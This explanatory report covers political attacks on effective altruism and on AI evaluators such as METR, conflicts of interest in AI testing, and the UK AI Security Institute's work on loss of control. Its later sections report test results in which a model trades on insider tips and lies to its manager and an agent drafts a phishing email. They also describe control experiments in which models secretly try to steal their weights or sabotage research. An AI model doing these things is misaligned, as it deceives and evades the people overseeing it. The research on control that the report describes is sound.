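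The administration rejected warnings about the dangers of AI. A top Pentagon official rejected one from an Anthropic researcher, Claims Journal reported on 11 September in *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Three days later, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Trump was largely dismissing the concerns as fearmongering, which put him at odds with both Congress and the industry's leaders. That day he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over," and called the idea a hoax. On social media he compared it to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia.

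In the same week, officials attributed the hoax to effective altruism. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the country would stay "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that demands for AI safety grew out of a "deep-rooted ideology" that he considered "pretty dystopian". During the contract dispute in February, he had called Amodei a liar with "a God-complex", according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, repeated his charge about the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

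Some of the coverage made the campaign look more concentrated in time than it was. Forlini quoted Hegseth's line about "sanctimonious rhetoric" alongside the September posts without dating it. Hegseth had written it more than six months earlier, about a contract.

The administration's main argument was that the safety views associated with EA would make America fall behind China. Forlini reported that officials also feared a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Someone can hold that position without any opinion about who funds AI safety. A White House official made a better argument to Axios, saying that if the companies thought the situation was so dire, "they have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". But a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, so even a sincere executive might wait for a government to slow everyone.

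Forlini argued that the administration was using "culture war rhetoric" to discredit wider fears about AI before they led to legislation. Effective altruism was an easy target because many of its members are educated, left-leaning and unusual in their opinions. But the fears had already spread far beyond the movement. In the *Politico* poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini suggested that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. One poll cannot confirm that, but it does show that the fear was common despite the attacks.

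### The attacks on METR

The campaign mattered to AI testing because the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, and companies would then need outside evaluators whom everyone trusted. METR, the non-profit that grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, was an obvious candidate and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that critics had singled out people at METR for their closeness to EA and to the companies they would be checking. She did not name the critics, but she reported that some White House officials and AI executives had a similar complaint, that existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies.

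The most specific complaint was that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is Christiano's wife, and that in September he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR answered that he joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. The dates help METR's case, but boards usually talk to candidates for some time before appointing them, and METR's reported answer did not cover when those talks began. That is a fair question whether or not either spouse has ties to effective altruism.

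Critics also pointed to an Anthropic employee who had recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and that people from the leading companies were well suited to judging models.

Other firms stood to gain if METR lost its standing. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many existing evaluations had a "performance-only view of the world". He wanted them to measure, for example, how often models create software vulnerabilities. His criticism may well be right, but his company competes with METR. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review one another's models, which some people thought unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

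Despite the attacks on METR, its president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee twelve days after Curi's article. The subcommittee, chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley, was examining attacks by AI agents. In his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter stressed that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had actually done. Republicans were evidently divided about whom to trust on the subject.

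### Was the call for a slowdown an EA plot?

The most detailed version of the accusation came from the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, at the end of October. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face incident and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter to win support for a slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter, and Wang traced their leaders and funders to the movement.

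Some of these links are real ties to EA. Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. Other links are remote. Wang noted that Hedley was a director of Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund, but Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. Two congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced AI bills two days after the incident became public, and Wang noted that both had taken donations connected with Anthropic.

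People with EA backgrounds clearly helped to organise the letter, and its organisers openly acknowledged the two groups' support. But organising a petition is ordinary politics, and a list of past jobs and donations cannot show that anyone had planned to exploit an incident that OpenAI's own agents caused. The press made the same mistake about the British taskforce in 2023, when it inferred from the advisers' careers that they had set the agenda of the Bletchley summit. If a donor had simply invented the concern, it would also be hard to explain why 1,300 people signed, many of whom risked annoying their employers.

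### Replies from the movement, and criticism from the other side

Effective altruists had been answering these charges since Sacks made them. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg in 2025 that AI could speed up science and economic growth but posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, said that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks believed, and that the similar language many of them used did not mean they were working together. He also argued that a risk is no less serious because rich people worry about it.

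Adelstein's other argument now looks weaker. He thought donors could not have manufactured the public's fears, because most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. Less than a year later, the *Politico* poll found that a majority took the danger of extinction seriously too. The more natural explanation is that people had watched AI systems become much more capable and had heard the heads of AI companies say they were frightened, though Sacks could treat the poll as proof that the propaganda had worked.

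By November 2026 the movement was also fighting the impression that it cares only about AI. An AFP report in Digital Journal described accusations of alarmism and "cult-like behavior". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the writer Abi Olvera replied by pointing to the movement's breadth. This may improve its image, but it does not answer officials who think its work on AI is harmful.

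Meanwhile, some people who fear AI had decided that EA was too friendly to the industry. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Dan Hendrycks made a related argument on the same website, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. Hendrycks runs the EA-funded Center for AI Safety, so opponents of EA would probably count him as part of it.

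Sacks and Williams want opposite things, but both start from the fact that many effective altruists work at Anthropic or fund research at AI companies. Sacks thinks this suggests that safety rules are a business strategy, while Williams thinks it suggests that the movement will not demand rules strict enough to stop its friends. Both could be partly right about particular people, but neither conclusion follows from these ties alone, because someone might join an AI company to restrain it and then either succeed or come to share its aims.

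### What had changed since 2024

The objections of 2026 came from more powerful people than those of 2023 and 2024, and they rested on different grounds.

| Date | Who objected | Target | Ground | Power to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties | NIST's planned research grants | No open competition; weak research | Oversight of NIST | NIST promised a reply |
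| March 2024 | Unnamed NIST staff, according to VentureBeat | Paul Christiano | Threat to the agency's objectivity | Could resign | The commerce secretary appointed him |
| April 2026 | The White House, according to the Washington Post | Collin Burns | Earlier work at Anthropic | Could remove him | He was out after four days |
| September 2026 | President Trump's officials | EA as a movement | Slowing America in a race with China | Control of federal policy and contracts | Trump rejected an international slowdown |

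The staff who reportedly objected to Christiano thought that a measurement agency should not take sides on forecasts of catastrophe. Trump's officials showed no such concern for neutrality in the September campaign. He had already decided that AI would not take over, and they attacked people for disagreeing. A NIST scientist who shared the staff's doubts in 2024 would have had good reason to dislike the campaign too, since the claim that "the whole thing is a hoax" is no easier to test in a laboratory than a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of doom.

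Sacks's charge against Anthropic is a harsher version of one argument from the earlier dispute. In 2023 the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji and the investors Andreessen Horowitz both warned that fear of AI could produce rules that protect the largest companies. As an adviser to the president, Sacks had more influence than Raji, who could only talk to reporters.

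## Does a tie to effective altruism show bias or a conflict of interest?

A tie to effective altruism (EA) does not by itself show a conflict of interest. It may show that someone already has a firm opinion about the danger of AI, or that one group of donors has funded much of their career, and either can affect their judgement. Critics of the two institutes often mixed these worries with complaints about shares in AI companies and neglect of AI's existing harms. These four objections need different evidence, and a safeguard against one may not work against another.

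| Objection | What would bear it out | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in a company under test | Shares, pay or a promised job, with dates | Disclosure, divestment, recusal |
| Dependence on one funder | A large share of income from that funder; grants that stop after unwelcome findings | Disclosure, open competition, several funders |
| Shared belief that prejudges the results | Errors that all point the same way; findings that sceptics cannot repeat | Published methods, mixed panels, outside replication |
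| Neglect of present harms | Budgets and staff time that leave out discrimination and fraud | Published priorities, mixed panels, separate funding |

### Money from the companies under test

An official who owns shares in an AI company gains when its models do well, and may favour the company without noticing. Nobody else can tell whether this has happened, so conflict-of-interest rules apply even to people who have done nothing wrong. The objection that an official has a financial interest is also the easiest to check, because there are records of shares and salaries.

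Ties to EA rarely create an interest of this kind, since a research grant does not rise in value when a model passes a test. If anything, the two sorts of tie bias a tester in opposite directions, because a shareholder would like reassuring results and someone who fears AI may be too ready to believe alarming ones. The two can still favour the same laws. As the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji feared in 2023, a licensing rule might please both a worried philanthropist and a large company that can afford the licence.

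Ian Hogarth came closest to a conflict of interest. He held shares in four companies within the British taskforce's scope, though he had no reported EA tie. He sold most of them at a fixed price, which was a good remedy. Among people with EA ties, Paul Christiano came closest through his seat on Anthropic's trust, which he gave up. Recusal can work for an adviser, who can leave the room when one company comes up, but it would have worked badly for Collin Burns. He had just left Anthropic, and a director who cannot deal with Anthropic's models misses a large part of the job.

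Officials also need to understand the industry to apply these rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. One academic told them that conflict reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older fields because ethics offices did not know the industry or the roles in it. Such an office could easily misjudge a seat on an AI company's trust.

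### Dependence on one funder

A research group that gets most of its money from one donor usually knows what the donor believes. If the donor thinks AI may cause a catastrophe, a researcher who decides the danger is small may expect fewer grants. Over the years such people leave or never join, and those who remain sincerely agree with the donor, without anyone having to lie or give an order. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies do something similar in universities, where they support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their view.

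EA donors have spent enough on AI safety research for the question of bias or conflict of interest to matter. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), cites a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to the field.

A grant is nevertheless weak evidence of what its recipient thinks. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used money from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fund to buy themselves out of teaching. They treated it like any other grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed considered this a problem because it is one way a movement's influence spreads. Counting grants will also overestimate how many recipients share the movement's beliefs.

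Better evidence would come from what happened to grantees after they reached conclusions the funder disliked. The press investigations of 2023 traced the money but did not look into this. Open Philanthropy has paid for some disagreement. In March 2023 it opened a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it could be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a tournament about existential risk. The funder evidently wanted to hear challenges, but a one-time prize does not cover the salaries a research group has to pay every year.

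This objection applies most closely to the Horizon fellows in Congress, because Open Philanthropy had effectively created the non-profit that paid them. In the British taskforce's circle, the nearest case is David Krueger, who received more than half of his reported EA-linked funding from Open Philanthropy. Staff at both institutes draw government salaries, so they don't depend on Open Philanthropy for income while they work there. But someone who expects to return to EA-funded research still has a reason to stay on good terms with the funder.

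Open competition would have answered most of the concern about NIST's planned grant to RAND, since rival bids would have shown whether RAND was the best choice. The problem is harder for independent evaluators such as METR, which refuses money from frontier AI companies. That protects it from the charge of a financial interest, but it must then find support among philanthropists or governments. Wei and colleagues suggested that fully funding NIST would help the government rely less on industry's expertise. Full funding would also reduce the government's reliance on philanthropists' expertise.

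### Beliefs that prejudge the results

Someone with no shares and no grants may still have made up their mind before the test begins. If everyone on the team has the same assumptions, they may not notice the bias.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest academic account of how such assumptions spread. Ahmed and colleagues argue that AI safety has become an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that the community's social life and its research sustain each other. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading papers from the same forums on how to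 make those models safer. Members then take their ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

Mentors, conferences and prizes can explain how a belief spreads, but they don't show whether it is true. Climate scientists have them too. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their analysis, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified the authors by the terms in their papers and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

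The safety researchers were only slightly more insular than the ethics researchers. About 74 per cent of collaborations that involved a safety specialist were with another safety specialist, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68 per cent. The division may be less sharp than these figures suggest, because half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. "Safety" here also includes technical work on making models robust, much of which has no obvious connection to EA.

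Members of a closed group can still disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how things might go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer, a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but more of them rejected standard views than the interviewer had expected. The sample was small, and people in the field ran the project.

Wei and colleagues use the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared assumptions and backgrounds. They were writing about industry, but the idea applies just as well to a philosophical movement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point about campaigners. It calls them "Baptists", after the story that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, one group for moral reasons and the other for profit. R Street argues that on a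 new subject, such campaigners can persuade officials to accept their framing of a problem and ignore others, and industry lobbyists can then bend the resulting rules in their favour.

Christiano is the closest case, since he published his forecasts of catastrophe before he took charge of testing. Recusal cannot help here, because people cannot withdraw from their own beliefs. Many of Wei's interviewees thought that specific measures against cultural capture would mostly fail. Wei and colleagues still suggest recruiting policymakers from more varied backgrounds, and one interviewee thought that making officials more aware of the problem would help.

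A more practical approach for a testing body is to build safeguards against bias into its procedure. The testers can publish their method and scoring rules before they begin, say what result would reassure them, and invite a sceptic from another laboratory to repeat the work. A run of alarming results that sceptics could not reproduce would be good evidence of bias. The NIST staff who reportedly objected in March 2024 could not have had such evidence, because Christiano had not yet run a test for the institute. It was reasonable for them to object to the risk of bias, but NIST knew how to manage that risk.

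### Neglect of present harms

Governments have limited money, staff and ministerial time, so work on a hypothetical AI takeover leaves less for problems such as a benefits algorithm that wrongly accuses people of fraud. The people it accuses are unlikely to have a lobbyist. This objection applies even if nobody is biased or corrupt, because honest officials could run excellent tests for the wrong risks.

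AlgorithmWatch's position paper makes this case carefully. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but reject the longtermist calculation, because multiplying by an almost infinite number of future people makes any present injustice look trivial. They think the method looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, yet it leaves no proper place for rights or dignity. They add that a survey of AI researchers collects personal judgements, not frequencies observed in repeated trials.

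This is a strong criticism of longtermism, but it is much weaker against an official who expects a disaster within ten years and fears for people already alive.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

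The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear in the larger third experiment.

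Reading five headlines is limited exposure, and members of the public do not set a testing institute's budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, which is what matters for the two institutes.

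*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that the institutional version of the distraction argument depends on several steps. On one account, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and more investment need not reduce concern about discrimination. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could be a real distraction.

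Other evidence also points towards the companies. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied 100 articles about the negotiations on the EU's AI law and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 examples of corporate influence over regulation or public debate. Claims that "regulation stifles innovation" or creates red tape were among the most common. People who make that argument usually want fewer rules on both present and future harms. The researchers counted what had reached print, so they may have missed less visible influence. Lobbying against rules is at least as plausible an explanation for weak action on discrimination as fear of extinction is.

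The closest case is the Bletchley summit, where participants prioritised frontier AI by agreeing new work on it and mostly leaving bias and privacy to existing forums. To show that work on present harms suffered as a result, critics would also have to find a programme on discrimination or fraud that shrank, or never started, because the money went to frontier testing. A published breakdown of spending would help to settle the question, and a separate budget for present harms would keep that money from going to frontier testing.

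### Who had the skills in 2023?

Defenders of the appointments can point out that in 2023 very few people outside the AI companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of those who had belonged to the EA network. A minister who excluded them would have had to rely on company employees or on people learning the job from scratch. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise usually get it from large technology companies, which have their own interests. An academic with an EA grant might well have seemed more independent than a company employee.

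The counterargument is that EA donors had determined who acquired the skills by paying for careers advice, research and prizes for years. Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, described this to Hendrix as a funnel that pulls scientists and policy specialists into one ideology, and said that EA and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships alone. If other donors had spent as much on training people to audit welfare or policing software, governments might have had different experts to hire.

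Both sides are largely right. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more conference papers purely on ethics (2,959) than purely on safety (2,874), so governments had another large group of researchers to draw on. Those researchers' experience in auditing systems for unfair treatment is useful to any testing body, but it would not have taught them to judge whether a model could help someone make a toxin.

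AI safety researchers had also cut themselves off from universities, which might have supplied more candidates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by building their own intellectual world, they avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

The shortage of testers was a good reason to hire from the EA network in 2023. That reason gets weaker each year, because a government that has had time to train its own testers is responsible for its pool of candidates.

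### Does it matter where the idea of AGI came from?

Some critics think claims about AGI are suspect because of the people who first made them. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile Torres make the best-known version of this argument. In a 2024 paper they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or the settlement of space.

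According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in the race to build AGI had written, used investigative reporting to trace financial links, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven movements share many members, a history that goes back to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, and a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. On DAIR's page about the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that prejudices such as racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, but concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views.

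Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that many arguments in Silicon Valley rest on shared assumptions that outsiders would find strange, but objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, and others will worry more about something else.

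Even if Gebru and Torres have the history right, it mainly explains why people tried to build AGI. Torres told Hendrix that people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI today without these ideologies. That may be true, but it is not evidence about whether a given model will resist correction. Astronomers kept the early observations of the planets even though astrologers had made many of them.

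People also make the same mistake in brief remarks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risk, gives the example of a *Washington Post* article that quoted critics saying that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison may describe how believers behave, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

The source of a claim matters when readers have to take it on trust. Christiano's estimate of a 15 per cent risk of losing control within three years rests partly on his judgement, which nobody can replicate in a laboratory, so it is fair to ask who his friends and funders have been, and whether equally qualified people outside that circle give a similar number. But if a testing team reports that a model copied itself to another computer in six trials out of ten, and publishes the logs, others can rerun the trials. The team's philosophy makes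 no difference to what they find. If the team keeps its methods secret, readers again have to take the result on trust.

Ties also affect how much weight agreement deserves. Agreement among a hundred experts who learned the subject from the same forums is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred who reached their views independently. The research by Ahmed and colleagues is directly useful on this point. A warning from someone who came to the subject by another route, as Geoffrey Hinton did through a career in neural networks, adds more evidence than another warning from the same group.

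### The same test for the critics

People who accuse others of regulatory capture often have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, and Yann LeCun, then of Meta, warned that the largest AI companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some companies' accusations and included these statements among their examples.

That claim can be checked, and the interviews gave it little support. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and most of those who discussed how capture might happen feared it would lead to weak rules or none. Companies using regulation to limit competition came up in only three interviews. One expert said this was not yet a goal because AI developers had not found a way to make money, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant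 when training a model could cost a billion dollars, which still seems right for the biggest models.

Wei's study needs the same scrutiny. He was a fellow at RAND, gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work, and RAND had taken millions from Open Philanthropy. The researchers looked only at corporate influence, though they mentioned in their limitations that other special interests can sway policy in different ways. A suspicious reader might find it convenient that they left out philanthropists. The funding gives no reason to disbelieve what the experts said about companies, but the study is not evidence that philanthropists have no influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the list of interested parties to teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, all of whom AI may threaten. It does so as part of a case against a central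 AI regulator, so it is not a neutral source either.

AlgorithmWatch campaigns on present harms and would probably gain if donors moved their money to that work. This interest doesn't affect its argument about multiplying by infinity, since anyone can follow the arithmetic. AlgorithmWatch's evidence of political influence is weaker. Loi and colleagues cite Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed as a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues call the placement a direct channel of influence, but it shows only that Katz had access.

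They also wrote in September 2025 that longtermism and EA fitted well with the Trump administration's politics, a month before David Sacks began publicly attacking Anthropic. Sacks had a background in venture capital and political reasons to want fast AI development. Both are reasons to check his claims about EA donors, but he was right that those donors had spent heavily on AI risk.

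## What has the UK institute said about AGI?

The UK institute began to discuss AGI in May 2025, when it announced research on how to keep such systems under control. In December 2025 it called AGI "plausible" in the coming years. In its main publications of 2023 and early 2024, the term appears only in the career histories of new recruits. The institute has written about loss of control since October 2023, and that work grew after ministers changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". None of its main reports from 2023 to 2025 contains the phrase "existential risk".

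### Loss of control without AGI, 2023 and 2024

Ian Hogarth wrote the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, without mentioning AGI, superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control. He described the danger in terms of specific skills, writing that a model that "advances towards human ability at writing software" could make cyberattacks worse, and that one that improved at biology could add to the threat from biological weapons. He came closest to talking about catastrophe when he introduced a partner, ARC Evals, which worked on "catastrophic risks from frontier AI systems".

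Seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that it was working with Apollo Research on "potential loss of human control over AI systems". Its researchers were also preparing four ten-minute demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, including one on this subject. Hogarth mentioned AGI only to describe Jade Leung's previous job at OpenAI.

DSIT went further in the institute's founding paper that November, writing that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". This is close to the usual definition of an existential risk, but DSIT used the word "existential" only for AI's "existential upsides". To guard against loss of control, the institute would test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt when people tried to intervene. It might also track whether AI could help build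 more powerful AI, which could bring rapid advances.

In her foreword to the paper, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good wrote this in a 1965 essay on "ultraintelligent" machines, just after remarking that people would need to keep such a machine under control. Readers who recognised the quotation would have seen that Donelan was alluding to superintelligence, a word the paper does not use. She also promised that the institute would move the discussion from "the speculative and philosophical" towards the scientific. That aim may help to explain the paper's vocabulary, since a laboratory can test whether a model deceives its operator, but not an AGI that nobody has built.

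In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, from February 2024, Hogarth (2024) introduced a new research director, Geoffrey Irving, as an "AGI safety pioneer" who had led Google DeepMind's AGI-focused safety team. The institute was evidently willing to hire people who had spent their careers on AGI. But Hogarth's list of planned tests referred to "autonomous systems", which might replicate, deceive people or create more powerful models. He also announced that David Krueger, the Cambridge academic with EA funding, was returning to academic work and advocacy.

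Hogarth published praise from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Yann LeCun, who had accused the other two of stoking fear. LeCun hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field "rife with wild speculations". If the institute wanted to keep LeCun's support, it had a good reason to avoid predictions about AGI, though Hogarth did not say that this affected his wording.

Four days later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, which included an account of the demonstrations at Bletchley. Three of them illustrated loss of control:

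- METR told an AI agent to steal a student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from.
- Apollo Research had a model manage a fictional company's shares and put it under pressure to make money. Given an illegal insider tip, the model traded on it 70 per cent of the time and often lied to its manager afterwards.
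- Redwood Research had a weaker model check code written by a stronger one. The weaker model missed deliberately planted flaws about half the time.

The institute warned that Apollo's result came from a single example in a simulation and did not show how likely such behaviour was in real use. It added that agents at the time regularly got stuck. All three partners belonged to the part of the taskforce's network that worked mainly on catastrophic risks or control, so the AI safety community clearly influenced how the institute explained the subject to ministers.

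In the same paper, the institute tested a language model for bias by asking it to recommend careers for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the parents were affluent. When they were less affluent, it did so 13 per cent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. A year later, ministers announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias.

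### The change from Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would continue to study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The press release did not mention loss of control.

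Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This was true of weapons and cyberattacks, but the founding paper had also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for early tests, and the institute had published its experiment with career advice.

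The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics of the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with such harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The article also cited Rishi Sunak's 2023 promise that the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all".

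In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) replied that his department was already dealing with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance. That answers the charge that the government had abandoned the subject, but those programmes gave the institute's researchers no reason to test the most advanced models for bias.

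Kyle also said in the letter that the institute would still study dangers that did not come from criminals or hostile states. Citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that people had to consider risks "from the models themselves". The AI Security Institute was more direct in a job advertisement. It repeated the ministers' examples of weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, added "the possibility of loss of control", and told applicants that the risks from AI "are not sci-fi, they are urgent". That spring, the institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* raised the possibility that developers would lose control of "highly intelligent AI systems".

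### Research on AI "past AGI"

techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates the institute's first full agenda under the new name to 6 May, less than three months after the renaming. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, AGI and superintelligence are future levels of ability that safety methods must be able to handle. One team was developing methods to remain sufficient as AI progressed "towards AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Another wanted to ensure that AI systems stay honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence".

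The first of the two teams works on control, which means limiting what an AI system can do even if it tries to cause harm. Developers might have a second model monitor its actions, or deny it access to sensitive files. The institute built ControlArena, a set of practice environments that imitate an AI company's computer systems. Researchers give a model a legitimate task and may also give it a secret one, such as stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or sabotaging safety research. They then see whether the controls catch it.

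The team uses the results in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In one sketch, a developer tries to show that an AI agent used inside the company will not leak sensitive information. The argument depends on three claims:

1. A team of testers drew out the agent's full ability to steal data.
2. The controls work at least as well in everyday use as they did in the test.
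3. The developer was cautious when it used the results to predict the chance of a leak.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. The institute expects today's control methods to become inadequate as models get better at evading them.

The second team works on alignment, so that AI systems do not attempt harm in the first place. A day after the agenda came out, the team wrote in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, a post on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI." The agenda on the institute's public website contains a similar admission. The sentence in the post is much blunter than anything in the renaming announcement.

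The team's first approach was debate, a way of training AI to be honest. AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, and the training rewards the winner. If a lie is harder to defend than the truth, the best way to win is to be honest. But a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. The team was working on new debate rules to prevent this.

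The team hoped eventually to obtain what it called an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a system will meet some standard, such as honesty, if its training has enough time, good human data and computing power. Even then, the system would have a small probability of error. Ordinary learning theory treats such errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might choose when to make them, so that it was honest 999 times in 1,000 and lied on the one occasion that mattered. The team conceded that it was "currently far from" being able to build a safety case on such guarantees.

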